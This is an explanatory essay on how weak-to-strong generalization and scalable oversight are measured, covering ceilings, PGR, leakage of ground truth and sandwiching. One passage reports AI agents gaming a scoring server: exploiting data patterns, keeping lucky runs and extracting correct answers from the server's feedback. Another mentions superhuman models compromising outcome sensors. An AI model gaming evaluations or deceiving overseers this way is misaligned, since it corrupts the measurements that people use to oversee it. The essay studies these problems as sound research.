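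On sofas, the student's IoU was 63.24, higher than that of both fully supervised models, which scored 54.44 without the extra images and 62.77 with them. The extra images improved the fully supervised model more on sofas than on any other class, so the model trained without them probably had too few sofa examples. On bookcases, the student scored 62.10, worse than the 67.65 from plain filled boxes.

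The validation photographs may show the same pieces of furniture as the training photographs. In a test on 2,000 photographs from new areas, the student scored 57.61 and the 1,822-mask ceiling scored 63.62. *R* fell from 96% to 91%, and PGR, again measured from the filled boxes, fell from 78% to 40%. The student's extra views of the training rooms may have helped it more on the validation images than elsewhere. Two more rounds of improving the masks with the network's own predictions raised the score in the new areas to 59.83.

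Language models have the same problem when the test topics change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies it in reward models. Students trained with the paper's method, ANCHOR, scored on average 0.11 points above the ceiling on the kind of data they had trained on. On unfamiliar data, they scored 5.45 points below a ceiling model trained on correct labels for that data, but only 0.23 points below one trained on correct labels for the original data. The other 5.22 points are the difference between the two ceiling models, which comes from the change of data and not from the weak labels. Reporting only the 0.23-point gap would therefore make the students look almost perfect, while a report of the 5.45-point gap alone would blame the weak labels for a loss they mostly didn't cause.

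### Does a weak supervisor help a model that has the right labels?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Vision Superalignment* that, with supervision from a weaker model, a stronger model can score higher than it does when fine-tuned on the whole labelled dataset. Most of their experiments are on image classification, using CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) or ImageNet. They also adapt a pretrained network to ImageNet and to iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), and test learning from few examples and from deliberately corrupted labels.

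Their training loss, AdaptConf, works like the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, except that the weight on the student's own answer, β, is different for each image:

β = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

*A* is the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and its own top answer, and *B* is the same quantity for the supervisor's top answer. Cross-entropy with a single answer is minus the logarithm of the probability given to it, so the formula simplifies to β = *q* / (*p* + *q*), where *p* is the probability the student gives its own answer and *q* is the probability it gives the supervisor's. When the two answers agree, β is 50%. If the student gives "leopard" 90% and the supervisor's answer, "sofa", 5%, β is about 5%, so the student would mostly follow the supervisor despite being confident in a different answer. This is the reverse of the stated aim, and two minus signs may be missing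 from the printed formula. With them, β would be about 95% in this example.

Guo and colleagues trained some students on the supervisor's labels alone and others on both those labels and ground truth. The next table gives the students' accuracy with AdaptConf, and PGR for those trained on the supervisor's labels alone.

| Supervisor → student | *w* | *c* | Weak labels only | PGR | Weak labels and ground truth |
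|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-100* | | | | | |
| ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 79.90 | 78.48 | 81% | 80.99 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 77.20 | 76.66 | 89% | 78.55 |
| MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | 66.85 | 75.26 | 72.93 | 72% | 76.58 |
| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | 66.85 | 80.43 | 74.67 | 58% | 80.98 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 79.90 | 79.04 | 84% | 81.06 |
| *ImageNet* | | | | | |
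| ResNet50 → ViT-B | 80.36 | 83.53 | 82.51 | 68% | 83.86 |

Every student that had only weak labels stayed below its ceiling. The students that exceeded their ceilings had the correct labels used to train the ceiling model as well as the supervisor's predictions. Applying the PGR formula to these students gives 104% to 128%, but those figures don't measure weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues had already distinguished their work from earlier experiments in which capable students also had access to ground truth.

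It is still surprising that a worse model's predictions help a network that already trains on the correct labels. One possible explanation is that the ceilings were trained with poorly chosen settings. The students in the last column beat their ceilings by only 0.3 to 1.4 points, and better settings for the ceilings might erase that lead. Guo and colleagues show how the students' scores vary with the settings of their loss, but give only one score for each ceiling. They also moved CIFAR-100 training from one processor to eight, and warn that some results may not match earlier papers. This evidence doesn't prove that the ceilings are too low.

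Another explanation is that the supervisor's probabilities act as regularization, meaning they keep the student from fitting its training examples too closely. Where a ground-truth label gives only "leopard", the supervisor might assign 70% to leopard, 25% to jaguar and 5% to house cat. Plain distillation, which trains the student on such probabilities without AdaptConf's self-training, beat the ceiling for 9 of the 11 CIFAR-100 pairs when the student also had ground truth, so these soft labels explain some of the gain. Making the labels less certain is probably not enough, though. The ImageNet training already included label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others, and students with ordinary ImageNet training still passed the ceiling models by about 0.7 points. This comparison assumes that the ceiling models were trained with label smoothing too.

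The third possibility is that the student exceeded the ceiling because only it was trained with the better loss. When MobileNet-V2 supervised ResNet50, plain distillation with ground truth reached 78.64 and AdaptConf reached 80.98, against a ceiling of 80.43. For that pair, the choice of loss determined whether the student passed the ceiling. To test this, one could train the ceiling model with the same loss, using a second copy of the large network in place of the weak supervisor. If the score rose just as much, the large network could have supplied everything the weak supervisor contributed.

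### PGR above 100% on mathematics questions

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports PGR above 100% for students that did not train on correct answers. A small chat model answers each mathematics question ten times, and the researchers keep the questions on which it is most consistent. They fine-tune a larger model on those answers, use it to answer the discarded questions, and again keep the consistent answers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on both sets.

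The floors and ceilings below follow from their reported accuracies and PGRs. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and MATH harder ones.

| Models and test | Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 120.5% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 126.8% |

They also report 121% for Llama 3 on MATH, but the accuracies printed for that case are inconsistent with one another.

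On the 500-question MATH test, the DeepSeek student got 109 right and its ceiling model got 98. If the two scores were independent, their difference of 2.2 points would have a standard error of about 2.6. The 1.1-point lead on GSM8K is also within its standard error. These are peak scores from several filtering thresholds, which favours the student. The improvement over plain fine-tuning is much more convincing, since PGR for Llama 3 on GSM8K rose from 7% to 120.5%. The results can fairly be read as showing that the student reaches its ceiling, but they don't yet establish that it exceeds it.

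The ceiling may also be systematically low. The supervisors are chat models, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the student learns from the solutions they write. The ceiling model starts from the same large base model as the student but learns from the benchmark's reference answers, so it misses any benefit from the chat models' style of explanation. For a closer comparison, the large model could write several solutions to each question and be trained on those that reach the correct answer.

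### Giving both models the same improvements

Burns and colleagues took this kind of precaution in the reward-modelling experiment described earlier. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training as the student, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points.

Even if the student and the ceiling model get the same extra training, PGR can rise simply because the supervisor didn't get it. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student 62 and the ceiling model 80, so PGR is 10%. If extra training adds 2 points to both the student and the ceiling model, PGR becomes 4 / 22, or 18%. Burns and colleagues therefore have a more persuasive result in their appendix, where PGR also improved when the supervisors got the extra training.

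Some improvements make little sense for a ceiling model. Khoreva and colleagues train their student to ignore uncertain pixels, but there is less reason to discard pixels when a person has drawn the mask. A confidence loss, which can help a student override wrong labels, might make a ceiling model override correct ones. Using such a method on the ceiling model could lower its performance and so inflate both metrics. It is safer to try every improvement on the ceiling model, choose the version that does best on separate validation data, and report that version's performance.

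The ceiling is meant to estimate the network's full ability. If the student still beats the ceiling by more than chance would explain, its score is evidence of what the network can do, and a PGR above 100% means that the estimate was too low. For someone buying labels, an *R* above 100% means that the cheap labels, used with the student's training method, produced a better network than the expensive labels used with the ceiling's training method.

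### When the ground truth is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the ground truth is correct, but it often isn't. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) reports that the outlines of COCO masks are generally coarse, based on an inspection of thousands of them. Annotators couldn't erase the inside of a shape, so objects with holes have solid masks. When one object partly hides another, some masks cover the hidden part and others go around it. The validation set also contains 410 pairs of nearly identical masks, involving about 2.3% of its objects. *COCONut* (2024) shows that its redrawn COCO masks overlap more closely with an expert's masks than the originals do.

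A student can score lower than the fully supervised model because its mask is more accurate than the ground truth. Suppose a ring covers 80 pixels and its hole 20, but the ground truth marks all 100 as ring. A student that finds exactly the 80 ring pixels gets an IoU of 80 / 100, or 80%. A fully supervised model that has learned from similar masks to fill in the hole gets 100%. *R* is then 80%, although the student's mask is perfect.

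*Seg-Zero* (2025) reports flawed labels in RefCOCO, a benchmark in which the model segments the object that a phrase describes. Its developers checked 100 random masks and judged that 5% got the object's size wrong and almost 70% had imprecise edges. They argue that these flaws lower their model's IoU because they did not fine-tune its segmentation component, while earlier teams fine-tuned theirs on the benchmark and could adapt to its flaws. The sample is small and the developers have an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. A fully supervised model trained on masks from the same annotators as the test masks could adapt to their flaws in the same way.

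Random mistakes in the test labels are less of a problem for PGR. If a share *e* of the answers in a yes-or-no test is flipped at random, a model's expected score changes from *x* to *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*x*. This is a linear rescaling, so it leaves PGR unchanged. With 10% of the labels flipped, scores of 60, 70 and 80 become 58, 66 and 74, and PGR is still 50%, while *R* rises from 87.5% to 89%. However, the smaller gap makes PGR more sensitive to sampling error.

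Systematic mistakes that the ceiling model has learned can reverse the result. For example, a test might have 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 50 of them with wrong labels. The student and the ceiling model each answer 855 of the other 950 correctly. On the 50 mislabelled questions, the student gives the true answer 45 times. The ceiling model trained on labels with the same mistakes, so it gives the true answer only 5 times. The supervisor gives the true answer on 675 of the correctly labelled questions and 25 of the mislabelled ones.

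| Answers used for scoring | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | R | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed labels | 70% | 86% | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| True answers | 70% | 90% | 86% | 105% | 125% |

Correcting the test labels moves the result from the first row to the second. The student's correct answers are now scored as correct, but the ceiling is too low because the ceiling model was still trained on flawed labels. To find out how well a model trained on correct labels would perform, researchers must also correct the training labels and retrain the ceiling model.

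## How much ground truth goes into a result before it is scored?

A student can depend on ground truth without training on it. Suppose a researcher trains 30 students on the same weak labels with different settings, scores each one against ground truth and reports the best. The result counts as weakly supervised, but someone who had only the weak labels could not have identified the best student. Neither *R* nor PGR accounts for this selection, which can raise both. In the earlier example, with a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 80, picking a student that scores 73 over a typical one that scores 70 raises *R* from 87.5% to 91% and PGR from 50% to 65%.

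Tuning the ceiling model on correct labels is not a problem, because full supervision includes it. But ground truth can reach the student through tuning, through a component trained on other people's annotations, or through months of research guided by the metric.

### Tuning on labels that the method is not supposed to have

Weakly supervised object localization means training a network to find the object in a photograph when the training labels give its class but not its location. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), trains an ordinary classifier and measures how strongly each part of the image supports the class. It then predicts a box around the parts that score above a threshold.

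Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that names alone do not contain enough information for this task. Their example is a duck on a pond. More duck photographs show water than show the duck's feet, so a classifier that has learned these statistics perfectly scores water as more duck-like than feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They prove that thresholding can find the whole object and nothing else only if every part of the object predicts the class at least as well as every part of the background.

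Choe and colleagues trace much of the missing information to tuning. Methods that followed CAM added new settings, such as how much of the image to hide during training. One team chose its threshold after looking at a few example outputs, and others compared settings on the test set.

Choe and colleagues divide each dataset into three non-overlapping sets of images. The large training set has only class names. A small second set has boxes or masks, which researchers may use for tuning or anything else. The third set is used only for the final score. Choe and colleagues gave CAM and five later methods the same fully labelled images and tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method. They also trained a simple "few-shot" network directly on the fully labelled images, without the weak labels, using 10 images per class on ImageNet and 5 on the other two datasets.

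| Method | ImageNet | CUB (birds) | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Best weakly supervised method | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| Few-shot network | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

The scores are averages over three network designs. On ImageNet and CUB, they are the percentage of photographs whose predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box. On OpenImages, they measure precision pixel by pixel.

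Earlier papers had reported a gain of about 5 points over CAM on ImageNet, using a measure that also required predicting the right class. Almost none of the progress remained when the methods were tuned equally. The few-shot network did best on all three datasets, so the boxes would have been more useful as training data than as a tuning set. It led on CUB partly because every picture there shows a bird, so even one box per class gives the network 200 examples of much the same object. On ImageNet, it needed 8 to 10 boxes per class to outperform CAM.

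A labeling budget should therefore include the tuning labels. Ten boxes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes comes to 10,000 boxes. Training on them won't always help as much as it did here, though. Khoreva and colleagues gained only 0.1 mIoU when they also trained their box-supervised network on real masks for 1,464 images, and they had used about as many validation masks to guide their design choices.

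The protocol still uses some ground truth, because Choe and colleagues score each method at whichever threshold works best on the test set. This compares the methods fairly, but someone with no test boxes couldn't do it. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, chose the model using class labels alone and the threshold using the image alone, and localization became significantly worse. They then generated approximate boxes automatically and tuned on those, which brought performance close to that achieved with real boxes. An *R* computed after that kind of tuning would measure the performance available to someone with only weak labels.

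### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

In weak-to-strong training, the stopping point may be the most valuable thing to tune. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between supervisor and student is large, the student often improves at first and then gets worse, well before it has seen every training example once. It gets worse because it has started to fit the supervisor's errors.

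A researcher who checks the student against ground truth during training can stop when its performance peaks. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Choosing the stopping point with the weak labels gained only about 5 points, so the other 10 depended on ground truth. On reward modelling, stopping at the peak typically added about 5 points over training to the end. Burns and colleagues note that the peak may slightly overstate performance, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

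"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes using ground truth to decide when to stop training as "cheating" and not a valid method, and uses it only to estimate how much a better stopping rule could gain. Combined with extra training on the text of the chatbot conversations, it raised PGR on reward modelling from roughly 10% to between 30% and 40%, close to the results on the other tasks. Reporting the higher figure as an ordinary result would have hidden the paper's most discouraging finding, the low PGR on reward modelling.

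The confidence loss makes the stopping point matter less. For large gaps, choosing it with ground truth instead of weak labels raised PGR by 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This advantage isn't visible from PGR alone, and it matters because a real user would have to choose the stopping point without correct answers.

Burns and colleagues also disclose that they scored students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. The median PGR of nearly 80% is for GPT-4 as the student, a model on which they had not tuned the confidence loss. But the median covers all 22 datasets, including those used in development. Comparing the held-out half with the other half would show how much the repeated scoring had inflated the result.

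### Outlines from other people's masks

Khoreva and colleagues trained their network on boxes, but they also used GrabCut+, whose boundary detector was trained on BSDS500, a collection of images on which people had marked the boundaries. These annotations weren't Pascal masks, but they still gave the method human-drawn outlines, which training on boxes is supposed to make unnecessary.

Khoreva and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the detector with one that had learned boundaries from the Pascal boxes alone. The score fell from 65.7 to 64.8 mIoU. That lowers *R* from 95% to 94%, with 69.1 as the ceiling, and PGR from 51% to 38%, with the human-drawn boxes as the floor. They call the effect minor, which is right for a buyer who wants to know the final quality, but the borrowed outlines supplied about a quarter of the method's gain over the plain boxes (0.9 of 3.5 points).

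They avoided a more serious leak by leaving out the step in which MCG normally ranks its candidate segments with a model trained on Pascal itself. Their network started from VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet's class labels, but so did the ceiling model, so both models had the help of those labels.

Recent methods rely on much more existing annotation. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) was trained on a very large number of annotated masks and can outline an object when a user clicks on it. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (Das, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM to turn points and scribbles into masks. Its method, SeSAM, separates the objects of a class, places five clicks on each and keeps the SAM mask that best fits the weak label. The student trains on these masks, the original labels and its own confident predictions. The paper reports *R* as "WvF", for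 weak versus fine supervision. On Pascal, with a DeepLabv3+ network, the results were as follows.

| Training method | Points: mIoU | Points: R | Scribbles: mIoU | Scribbles: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 61.6 | 77.4% | 69.7 | 87.6% |
| Weak labels and the network's own predictions | 68.4 | 86.0% | 71.3 | 89.6% |
| Masks from SAM, used without adaptation | 38.4 | 48.3% | 70.3 | 88.4% |
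| SeSAM | 75.3 | 94.7% | 78.1 | 98.2% |

The ratios imply a fully supervised score of about 79.5 mIoU. For points, adding SAM to the method in the second row closes about 62% of the remaining gap to full supervision. The third row shows that SAM's masks alone don't do this, so Das and colleagues' method accounts for part of the gain.

On the Cityscapes street scenes, Das and colleagues reach 94% of fully supervised performance with scribbles that take about 2% of the annotation time. In a footnote, they acknowledge the masks used to train SAM and argue that reusing it for new segmentation tasks spreads the cost of those masks. A buyer can accept this argument, because they pay nothing extra for the masks, and the result fairly describes the new work required. It is much weaker evidence that a network can learn segmentation from scribbles, since most of the information about outlines may have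 come from SAM's masks.

*TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM3, a newer version of SAM that finds an object in an image from its name. SAM3 usually draws good outlines but often misnames or misses objects. When Zhu and colleagues kept SAM3's masks and supplied the correct categories, its score on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, rose by 47.2 mIoU. They therefore left SAM3 unchanged and used image tags to train a small add-on that corrects its recognition, so the tags don't have to teach the network anything about outlines.

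The next table compares SAM3 as released with two versions of the add-on, one trained on tags from people and the other on tags from Qwen3.8, a model that takes both images and text. The ceiling is the score of the best mask-trained network in the paper's comparison, and the floor for PGR is the unmodified SAM3's score.

| Dataset | Labels for the add-on | mIoU | Ceiling | R | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
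| ADE20K | None (SAM3 as released) | 37.5 | 61.2 | 61% | 0% |
| | Tags from Qwen3.8 | 47.0 | 61.2 | 77% | 40% |
| | Tags from people | 52.7 | 61.2 | 86% | 64% |
| Cityscapes | None (SAM3 as released) | 66.9 | 85.4 | 78% | 0% |
| | Tags from Qwen3.8 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 91% | 61% |
| | Tags from people | 80.3 | 85.4 | 94% | 72% |
| iSAID (aerial images) | None (SAM3 as released) | 27.6 | 69.7 | 40% | 0% |
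| | Tags from Qwen3.8 | 57.4 | 69.7 | 82% | 71% |
| | Tags from people | 61.4 | 69.7 | 88% | 80% |

On Cityscapes, SAM3 gets 78% of the best fully supervised score without any image tags. An *R* of 94% for "image tags" would include that 78%. With the unmodified model as the floor, PGR measures only what the tags added.

The ceilings are less satisfactory because they come from other networks. SAM3 trained on each dataset's own masks would be a better ceiling and might score higher. The human-tagged version has an *R* of 103% on the aerial images if the ceiling is PEM, a weaker mask-trained network that scored 59.7 on them.

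Readers can allow for borrowed supervision only if they know about it. *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that train on image tags, has a table column that marks whether each method also uses SAM or CLIP. The same column would be useful beside any published *R*.

### Answers in the pretraining data

Language models also learn from human supervision through the pretraining leakage described earlier. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of the tasks, giving the largest models five correctly answered examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning, so the knowledge from pretraining was fairly easy to bring out.

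Unlike the help that SAM gives a segmentation student, this leakage can raise both the student's score and the ceiling, because the ceiling model has the same pretraining as the student. PGR may therefore still be accurate for that pair of models, but it becomes a less reliable predictor for future ones. If a superhuman model knows things that no person has written down, that knowledge may be harder to bring out with weak labels, and today's PGR would be too optimistic. The ImageNet experiment showed that some generalization remains without the leak, but not how much of the PGR on the language tasks depends on the leak.

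### AI agents with a scoring server

Tuning and early stopping use ground truth to choose among a few versions of one method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents use ground truth to search for the method itself. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing their findings. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion.

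The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions to a server and get back a PGR as often as they liked. The human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 by tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

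Some test questions came from datasets the student had not trained on, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Thousands of scores can guide a search, even though each one reveals little about the correct answers.

Luck alone probably does not explain a 74-point rise in PGR, from 0.23 to 0.97. If 1,000 methods were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 5 points, the best would look about 16 points better than it was. But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many training runs, or used the server's feedback to work out correct answers. On coding questions, some obtained the answers without using either model. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of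 submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

The search suggests that the larger model could nearly reach its ceiling on the task without training directly on correct labels. But a team with only the weak supervisor's labels would have had no server with which to identify the good method among the many candidates. A better test of a method found this way is to apply it unchanged to something new.

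Wen and colleagues did this with two of the agents' methods, on datasets for checking mathematical answers and computer code. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method worked on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's untrained guesses, which the method relied on, were much weaker. These results are the strongest evidence that the agents had found something more general than a way to score well on one test. But if the new settings were chosen using ground truth, a team without correct answers could not expect the same results.

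They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had reached 0.78 on the original task, but here it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they asked the model for its preferences too simply, and they haven't yet tried richer ways of asking. They also warn that the agents tend to find tricks specific to particular models and datasets, and that testing on unfamiliar questions does not reliably expose these tricks. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well on questions that were meant to be unfamiliar. They recommend searching over several kinds of task at once and then testing on entirely new datasets.

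## Can either ceiling be measured when supervisors are outmatched?

Anthropic's agents could search for a better training method because a server held the correct answers. People who supervise a model that knows more than they do may have only a few correct answers, or none. The number they have determines what they can still measure.

### Labels for scoring and labels for training

Researchers use ground-truth labels both to score models and to train the ceiling model. Scoring the supervisor and the student often takes only a small test set. With 400 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Training the ceiling model usually takes far more labels, such as the 40,000 used for the ceilings in the ImageNet experiment.

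A team with enough labels for both can compute *R* and PGR. A team with only a small trusted test set can measure the floor *w* and the student score *s*, so it can tell whether the student beat its supervisor and by how much. It can't compute either ratio, because both contain the ceiling *c*, but it can set a lower limit on each. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a student at 70% with a supervisor at 60% has an *R* of at least 70% and a PGR of at least 10 / 40, or 25%, provided the ceiling is above the floor. With the ceiling of 80% from the earlier example, the true values are 87.5% and 50%.

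The team could also use some of its trusted labels to estimate a rough ceiling, since a few correct examples in a prompt sometimes work about as well as fine-tuning. But if the model's knowledge is harder to elicit, this estimate will be too low and will inflate both metrics.

A team with no correct labels doesn't know even *s*. The following table places three tasks on this scale.

| Task | Labels for scoring | Labels for the ceiling model | What researchers can measure |
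|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenting ordinary photographs | People can draw them | People can draw them, at a price | *w*, *s*, *c* and both metrics |
| Chess puzzles | The puzzles come with solutions | The puzzles come with solutions | *w*, *s*, *c* and both metrics |
| Judging work that no human can evaluate | None | None | How often student and supervisor disagree |

The ceiling can be measured even when the supervisor is outmatched, if the correct answers are available from another source. A weak chess player may never find the best move in a puzzle, but the dataset that Burns and colleagues used includes a sequence of optimal moves for each one. The ceiling becomes hard to measure when nobody has the answer, which Burns and colleagues expect for tasks that only superhuman models can solve.

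### Why human labels can't supply a superhuman ceiling

A company in that position might treat its best reviewers' answers as ground truth. Suppose the reviewers are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the model could be right on 95%. If the company trains a ceiling model on the reviewers' answers, it repeats the student's training run, with the same network and the same labels. The two scores would be equal apart from random variation, and *R* would be 100% no matter how little of the model's knowledge the training had brought out.

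Scoring against the reviewers' answers would go wrong too. A model that copied those answers, mistakes included, would score 100%, while a model that was right on 95% of the questions would score only 68% if its mistakes were unrelated to the reviewers' (70% × 95% where both are right, plus 30% × 5% where both are wrong). The reviewers themselves would score 100%, so the floor would already be the maximum score and there would be no gap for PGR to measure.

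More careful reviewers would make fewer mistakes, but the problem would remain on any question where the model is right and they are not. Researchers therefore look for similar situations in which a person or some other source can still supply the correct answers.

### Weaker models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues could measure the ceiling in their experiments, so the resulting PGR is a real measurement, but only for the pair of models tested. It carries over to people supervising a superhuman model only if pretraining leakage and the student's skill at predicting human mistakes both make little difference.

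The size of the gap also has to carry over. Burns and colleagues ask whether scaling laws, curves fitted to results from models of different sizes, could predict the student's error across many orders of magnitude, but they leave the question open. Curves fitted to their own results would slope in opposite directions for the language tasks and for chess.

They also suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models, which is feasible today. If the results resembled those with small models as supervisors, human mistakes would be less of a worry. Adults would still know the answers to the questions the children label, so this would test the effect of changing the kind of supervisor, but not the effect of lacking ground truth.

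### Experts who know what the supervisors don't

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra's *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed "sandwiching", in which a model's ability lies between that of a less capable group of people and a more capable one. The less capable group has to train or help the model until it gives the judgements the more capable group would have given. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on more medical research than any doctor has read.

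Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a protocol in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts work on the model until they believe it performs well, without help from experts or expert-written material. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. That second model provides a ceiling and the unaided non-experts provide the floor, so a full sandwiching experiment could yield a PGR.

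Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and nobody trained the model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY and were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. The bottom two rows of the table apply the PGR formula to the reported accuracies, with a published estimate of expert accuracy as the ceiling.

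| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap closed, with people alone as the floor | 55% | 63% |
| Gap closed, with the model alone as the floor | 40% | 37% |

People using the assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone, although how much of the gap they closed depends on the floor. The ceiling is less reliable, because the MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of experts would perform and the QuALITY figure comes from people without a time limit. Neither measures what the model could do under expert supervision. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that, without experts in the study, they could not measure the best performance an expert could have got from the model.

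The protocol was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question, to help them notice which strategies worked. This probably taught them little about the subject matter, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions. But people supervising a superhuman model would have no such feedback and might badly misjudge the result. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but they were right on only 81% of them. Without the answer key, they would have thought they had made almost no mistakes on those questions.

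It was also difficult to ensure that participants knew less than the model, as sandwiching requires. On each of the two tasks, one of the five participants, working alone, beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues therefore excluded both people from the analysis. They note that excluding them makes it harder to observe cases in which the assistant doesn't help.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the protocol to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the rest to a model. It measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision. The experiment stops at the product requirements document because reviewing a large finished program takes considerable expertise and makes it hard to separate misunderstood requirements from programming errors. Stopping there makes an expert comparison practical,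 but a good requirements document doesn't guarantee a safe program.

These results can help with superhuman models only if a method that works when some experts outperform the model keeps working when none do. Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect this for models slightly better than the best humans, if the method has worked across several subjects and for people at several levels of ability, and if no expert knowledge has made its way into the tools. One commenter on the post is less hopeful, arguing that business owners have faced much the same problem for centuries when they need lawyers to write contracts, and that owners who know the law still get better contracts.

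Even if the method still works when supervisors are outmatched, we can't measure its success in the same way. In an appendix, Cotra asks how we would verify that a model is doing its best when there is "no reference model trained on a ground truth signal" to compare it with. Sandwiching can give us reason to trust a training method in that situation, but it can't provide the missing *c*.

### Outcomes that can be checked

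Some tasks have a result that anyone can check, even if nobody could have produced it. Cotra's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. It probably makes moves that the best players couldn't reliably recognize as good, but the rules determine who won. Researchers could therefore train one copy of the model on human judgements of its moves and another on wins and losses, and use the second copy's performance as the ceiling.

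Other outcomes become known only later. Suppose investors judge a model's stock recommendations and researchers train a student on their judgements. After a year, the researchers can use the stock prices to score both the investors and the student, and to train a ceiling model on the recommendations whose outcomes are now known. They would have to train the ceiling model from the old pretrained model, since a newer model's training data might include the price changes. They could then calculate PGR as usual, but a year late.

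This works only if the outcome becomes known regardless of what anyone decides. A stock's later price is known whether or not the investors bought it. But if a company rejects a bridge design, nobody finds out whether the bridge would have stood, and the designs it did build are a biased sample because reviewers chose them.

The checkable part of a task must also represent the part that matters. A program may pass mechanical tests of its results and still contain a security flaw that nobody wrote a test for. A PGR calculated from those tests would accurately measure performance on them but might be a poor measure of safety.

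Cotra expects outcome checks to fail eventually for strongly superhuman models, because these models could compromise the cameras and sensors people use to observe outcomes. Cotra therefore describes relying on outcomes as "kicking the can down the road". This objection applies to very capable systems that act in the world, and is much weaker for a model that solves chess puzzles.

### What disagreement reveals

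Without any ground truth, a team can still give the student and its supervisor the same questions and count how often their answers differ. Call this share *d*. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those questions add equally to *s* and *w*. The difference between the two scores must come from the disputed questions:

s − w = (share where only the student is right) − (share where only the supervisor is right)

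The student's accuracy *s* can differ from the supervisor's accuracy *w* by at most *d*, the share of questions they answer differently. If they differ on 3% of questions, the student can't be more than 3 percentage points better, and we can know this without any correct labels.

On yes-or-no questions, one of the two is right in every dispute. Let *q* be the share of disputes in which it is the student. Then

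s − w = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

Suppose *d* is 20%. If the student is right in 80% of the disputes, the gain is 20% × 0.6, or 12 points. If it is right in 40%, the gain is 20% × (−0.2), so the student is 4 points worse than its supervisor. It has to be right in more than half of the disputes to outperform its supervisor. With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong in the same dispute, so being right in fewer than half can be enough.

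High disagreement is therefore not a sign of success. A student that guessed at random would disagree with its supervisor on half of yes-or-no questions. If the supervisor were right on 80% of the questions, the student would be right in only a fifth of those disagreements and would score 30 percentage points lower than the supervisor.

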